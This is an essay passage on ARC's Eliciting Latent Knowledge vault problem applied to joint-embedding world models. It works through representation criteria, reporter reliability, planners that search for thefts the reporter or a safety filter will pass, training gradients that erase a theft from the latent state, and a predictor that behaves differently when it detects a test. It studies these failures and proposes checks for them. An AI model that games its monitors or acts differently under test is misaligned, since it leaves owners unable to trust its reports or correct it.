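Sometimes a question relies on a mistaken concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while the people it serves blame a vapor called miasma. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers want the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to it. If a poisoner worked through the guest list, they want the AI to answer that there was no miasma. They wouldn't accept such a case as a counterexample, since the concept of miasma is too vague to settle the right answer. The example still suggests that a faithful translation may have to match a mistaken concept to whatever in the latent state produces the pattern the concept is used to explain.

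To check a translation, the owner has to establish, without relying on the reporter, what the latent state represents. *Representation in large language models (2025)* discusses three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use this information for its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* formalizes the first criterion as a requirement that the mutual information between the activations and the property, I(h(*x*); Z), be high enough for a probe to succeed.

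*Language Models as Models of Language (2024)* describes an experiment for each criterion. The owner of a model trained on screens that sometimes come down could run these experiments as follows.

1. Train a probe to read from the predictor's activations whether the diamond is present.
2. Remove this information from the activations. If the model was using it, its forecasts of what appears when a screen comes down should get worse.
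3. Find cases where the model wrongly expects an empty pedestal, and shift the activations toward "present". If they were misrepresenting the diamond, the forecasts should improve.

The owner needs the second experiment because the probe might be computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the predictor. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* explains this problem with Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. A powerful probe could extract the list of past moves from the network's activations and work out the board position itself. Researchers tested this by editing the apparent representation of the board, and the network's predicted moves changed as expected. In the vault, a powerful probe might infer the theft from the planned actions, even if the predictor never did.

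Philosophers disagree about the third criterion, the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* keeps it, and suggests that a network that carries out an algorithm almost perfectly could count as misrepresenting something where it departs from the algorithm. The criterion is worth keeping for the vault, because if a latent state could never be wrong, translating it correctly would be the same as describing the room correctly.

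### Reliability

People also call a scale honest, meaning only that its readings are right. By this standard, the reporter's honesty depends only on how often "safe" is true, whatever the latent state. If it answers "safe" when a theft has happened behind a screen, it has failed, whether or not the model knew about the theft. The owner can check the answers against facts established some other way.

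On Dretske's strict notion of indication, a state indicates a fact only if the fact holds and the state guarantees it, given certain background conditions. For a camera, one of these conditions is that nobody has put a screen in front of the lens. Tampering breaks the conditions, so the value of a reliability claim depends on the range of situations it covers.

The toy vault shows how much this matters. The human simulator answers "safe" whenever the camera shows a diamond, which happens with probability 0.90 under the guarding plan and 0.99 under the stealing plan. If a fraction *t* of the plans are thefts, the probability that the diamond is there when the reporter answers "safe" is

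0.90(1 − *t*) / [0.90(1 − *t*) + 0.99*t*]

A "safe" report is correct 98.9% of the time if one plan in a hundred is a theft, and 47.6% of the time if half of them are. The toy vault's planner always chooses the theft, so *t*, the fraction of plans that are thefts, is 1 and every "safe" is wrong. An owner who tested the reporter on plans with few thefts would have judged it highly reliable.

An owner mostly wants reliable answers, whereas ARC asks for answers that report what the world model represents. A second camera that the plan didn't cover could make the answers reliable without using the world model at all. A reporter that translates the world model perfectly will still be unreliable about anything the model doesn't represent. That wouldn't make the reporter dishonest, because the encoder failed to capture the information.

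### No reward for misleading

Marsili notes that biologists often use "lying" to mean any deception, even by animals that may have no intentions. Smith's 2004 definition of lying includes any behavior "the function of which is to provide others with false information", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it as a rival to the traditional definition. Smith's definition requires neither words nor beliefs, so it could apply to a world model.

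Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other vervets respond by running up trees, looking up or looking down. *Teleosemantics* argues that these responses fix what each call represents, because running up a tree is the right thing to do only if there is a leopard. A monkey might give the leopard call when there is no leopard, then eat the fruit that the others leave behind. If monkeys do this because it has brought callers fruit, the false call has the function of misleading, whatever the caller is thinking.

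The corresponding standard for the vault is that neither training nor planning may reward a state for misleading whoever reads it. One could test this by changing the reader. In ARC's original vault, people rate the predicted footage. If they approve any plan that shows them a diamond, the expected rating is 0.99 for stealing it and 0.90 for guarding it. With raters who know what is in the room, the rating for stealing falls to 0 and the rating for guarding stays at 0.90. Stealing was rated higher only because it misled the original raters, so the vault fails the standard.

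In the joint-embedding version, the planner's calculation does not include a reader, so stealing still scores better however well informed the owner is. It scores well because it matches the goal image, and the owner's false belief is a side effect. By the biologists' strict standard, nothing has rewarded the planner for misleading the owner, yet it still chooses the theft.

The owner could adopt a broader standard, under which no misleading state may score better than an accurate one, whatever the reason. The toy vault fails that standard. But this standard is much harder to check, because the owner has to know which states are misleading, and that requires someone to know the truth about the room in at least some cases. ARC's training methods also lack that information for the hardest plans.

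### Transparency

One could leave honesty out and ask only that people be able to read the world model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* takes a similar position. It argues that if people could fully understand and edit an AI's world model, that would be enough to align the AI, even if its plans and values remained opaque, and would also solve ARC's problem.

Part of the argument is that many components of an advanced AI must use the same world model, so its contents need a consistent format, which people could learn to read all at once. Current joint-embedding models give this argument little support. In LeWorldModel, for example, only the predictor and a distance formula use the embeddings. The essay also mentions evidence against language models having a single consistent store of facts. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then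 described the tower as being there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome.

Transparency fails if the latent state contains a fact that the owner can't find. This can happen when the information is present in an unusable form. As Baker and colleagues point out, signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple decoder could extract it. A developer could test transparency by training a model in a simulator where some screens hide thefts and are later removed, then counting how many of the thefts an auditor finds from the latent states alone. If the state contains nothing about the diamond, a good audit shows that, which is more useful to the owner than a confident "safe".

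We would still need translation if we dropped the word "honest", because nobody can see a theft in 192 numbers without a tool. That tool can be unfaithful or unreliable, just as a reporter can. It seems clearest to use "honest" only for faithful translation, if we use it at all, and to state separately how reliable the answers are. Otherwise, an owner who hears that a reporter is honest will assume both that it translates faithfully and that its answers are reliable.

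### Plans that pass the reporter

Even a good reporter can give misleading answers if a planner searches for plans that the reporter will approve. Suppose a tenth of all candidate plans are thefts, and the reporter passes every safe plan and one theft in a thousand. An owner who picked at random among the plans that pass would choose a theft about once in 9,000 times. But a planner that compares 10,000 plans using the same reporter tries about 1,000 thefts. If the reporter's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one theft passes, and the planner will then choose it. The same would happen with a safety filter.

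The owner could keep the reporter out of the search and consult it only about the winning plan. The reporter would then catch 99.9% of the thefts that win. But if the owner responds to every rejection by asking for the next-best plan, the reporter is back in the search. If all 1,000 thefts rank above the best honest plan, the chance of accepting one is again 63%.

Faithful translation does not protect against some of these plans. The search may find a plan in which the diamond is stolen but the predictor's latent state represents it as safe. The translator would then correctly report what the latent state contains. Freezing the reporter, as LeCun proposed for an agent's built-in costs, would not help either.

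### Gradients that reach the encoder

If developers train the reporter together with the world model, the reporter's errors can also change the latent state. The combined loss is

prediction loss + λ · SIGReg + β · reporter loss

where β sets how much the reporter's answers matter. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder to lower the whole sum, including the last term.

In the earlier example, a screen darkens one corner of the picture too slightly for viewers to notice. One number in the embedding, *d*, is 1 for an uncovered diamond and 0 for a theft behind this screen. The reporter starts as a good translator and outputs *d*. Viewers label both pictures "safe", which counts as 1, so the reporter's squared error on the theft is (*d* − 1)². Its slope at *d* = 0 is −2. If each training step changes *d* by 0.1 times the slope, in the direction that reduces the error, *d* for the theft rises to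 0.2, then to 0.36, and after ten steps to 0.89.

The reporter in this example is unchanged and still outputs *d* exactly. Its answers would therefore pass any check against the latent state, but the state now records almost no difference between a safe diamond and a stolen one. Real training would also change the reporter, and the prediction loss might keep the state from losing this information if knowing about the dark corner improved the forecasts. But as discussed in earlier sections, recording a fact that rarely affects what the camera shows may barely lower that loss.

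Developers can prevent this by blocking the reporter's gradient, so that the reporter learns from the embeddings without altering them. But this also stops correct labels from an operator from pushing the encoder to keep the dark corner. A company can still select for the same loss of information, more slowly, if it trains 20 encoders and keeps the one whose reporter agrees best with viewers.

A developer could check for the damage by saving a copy of the encoder before the joint training, then training new probes on both versions using screens the developer installed. Comparing the probes would show whether the dark corner had become harder to read.

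### Models that intend to deceive

Neither the search nor the gradient requires an intent to deceive the owner. Grice describes someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect that man. The handkerchief makes no statement, but the person who left it intends to deceive. The screen in the vault also misleads without making a statement, but a planner may have put it there without representing the owner at all.

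A person can still use such a system to lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can lie to one another through machines. For example, a company would be lying if it trained a reporter to print "safe" in cases the company knew to be thefts so that customers would trust the vault.

The model itself could intend to deceive only if it represented what the owner believes, had a goal that a false belief would serve, and chose its output for that reason. An experimenter could look for this by changing the model's information about what the owner already knows while keeping the facts about the vault the same. If the model's output changed in whatever way kept the owner ignorant, that would be evidence of intent. This test can't be run on LeWorldModel, because neither its inputs nor its training recordings contain anything about an owner's knowledge.

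Christiano and colleagues treat predictors that have learned to optimize as a separate and possibly harder case. Such a predictor might, for example, use an inner model to select the calculations that will give the lowest loss. They think a powerful one could probably detect whether an input could have appeared in training, and might behave very differently on inputs that couldn't have. They have "very little idea" how hard it would be to elicit such a system's knowledge. Limiting the search and blocking the reporter's gradient would not be enough, since the system could answer correctly whenever it detected a test.
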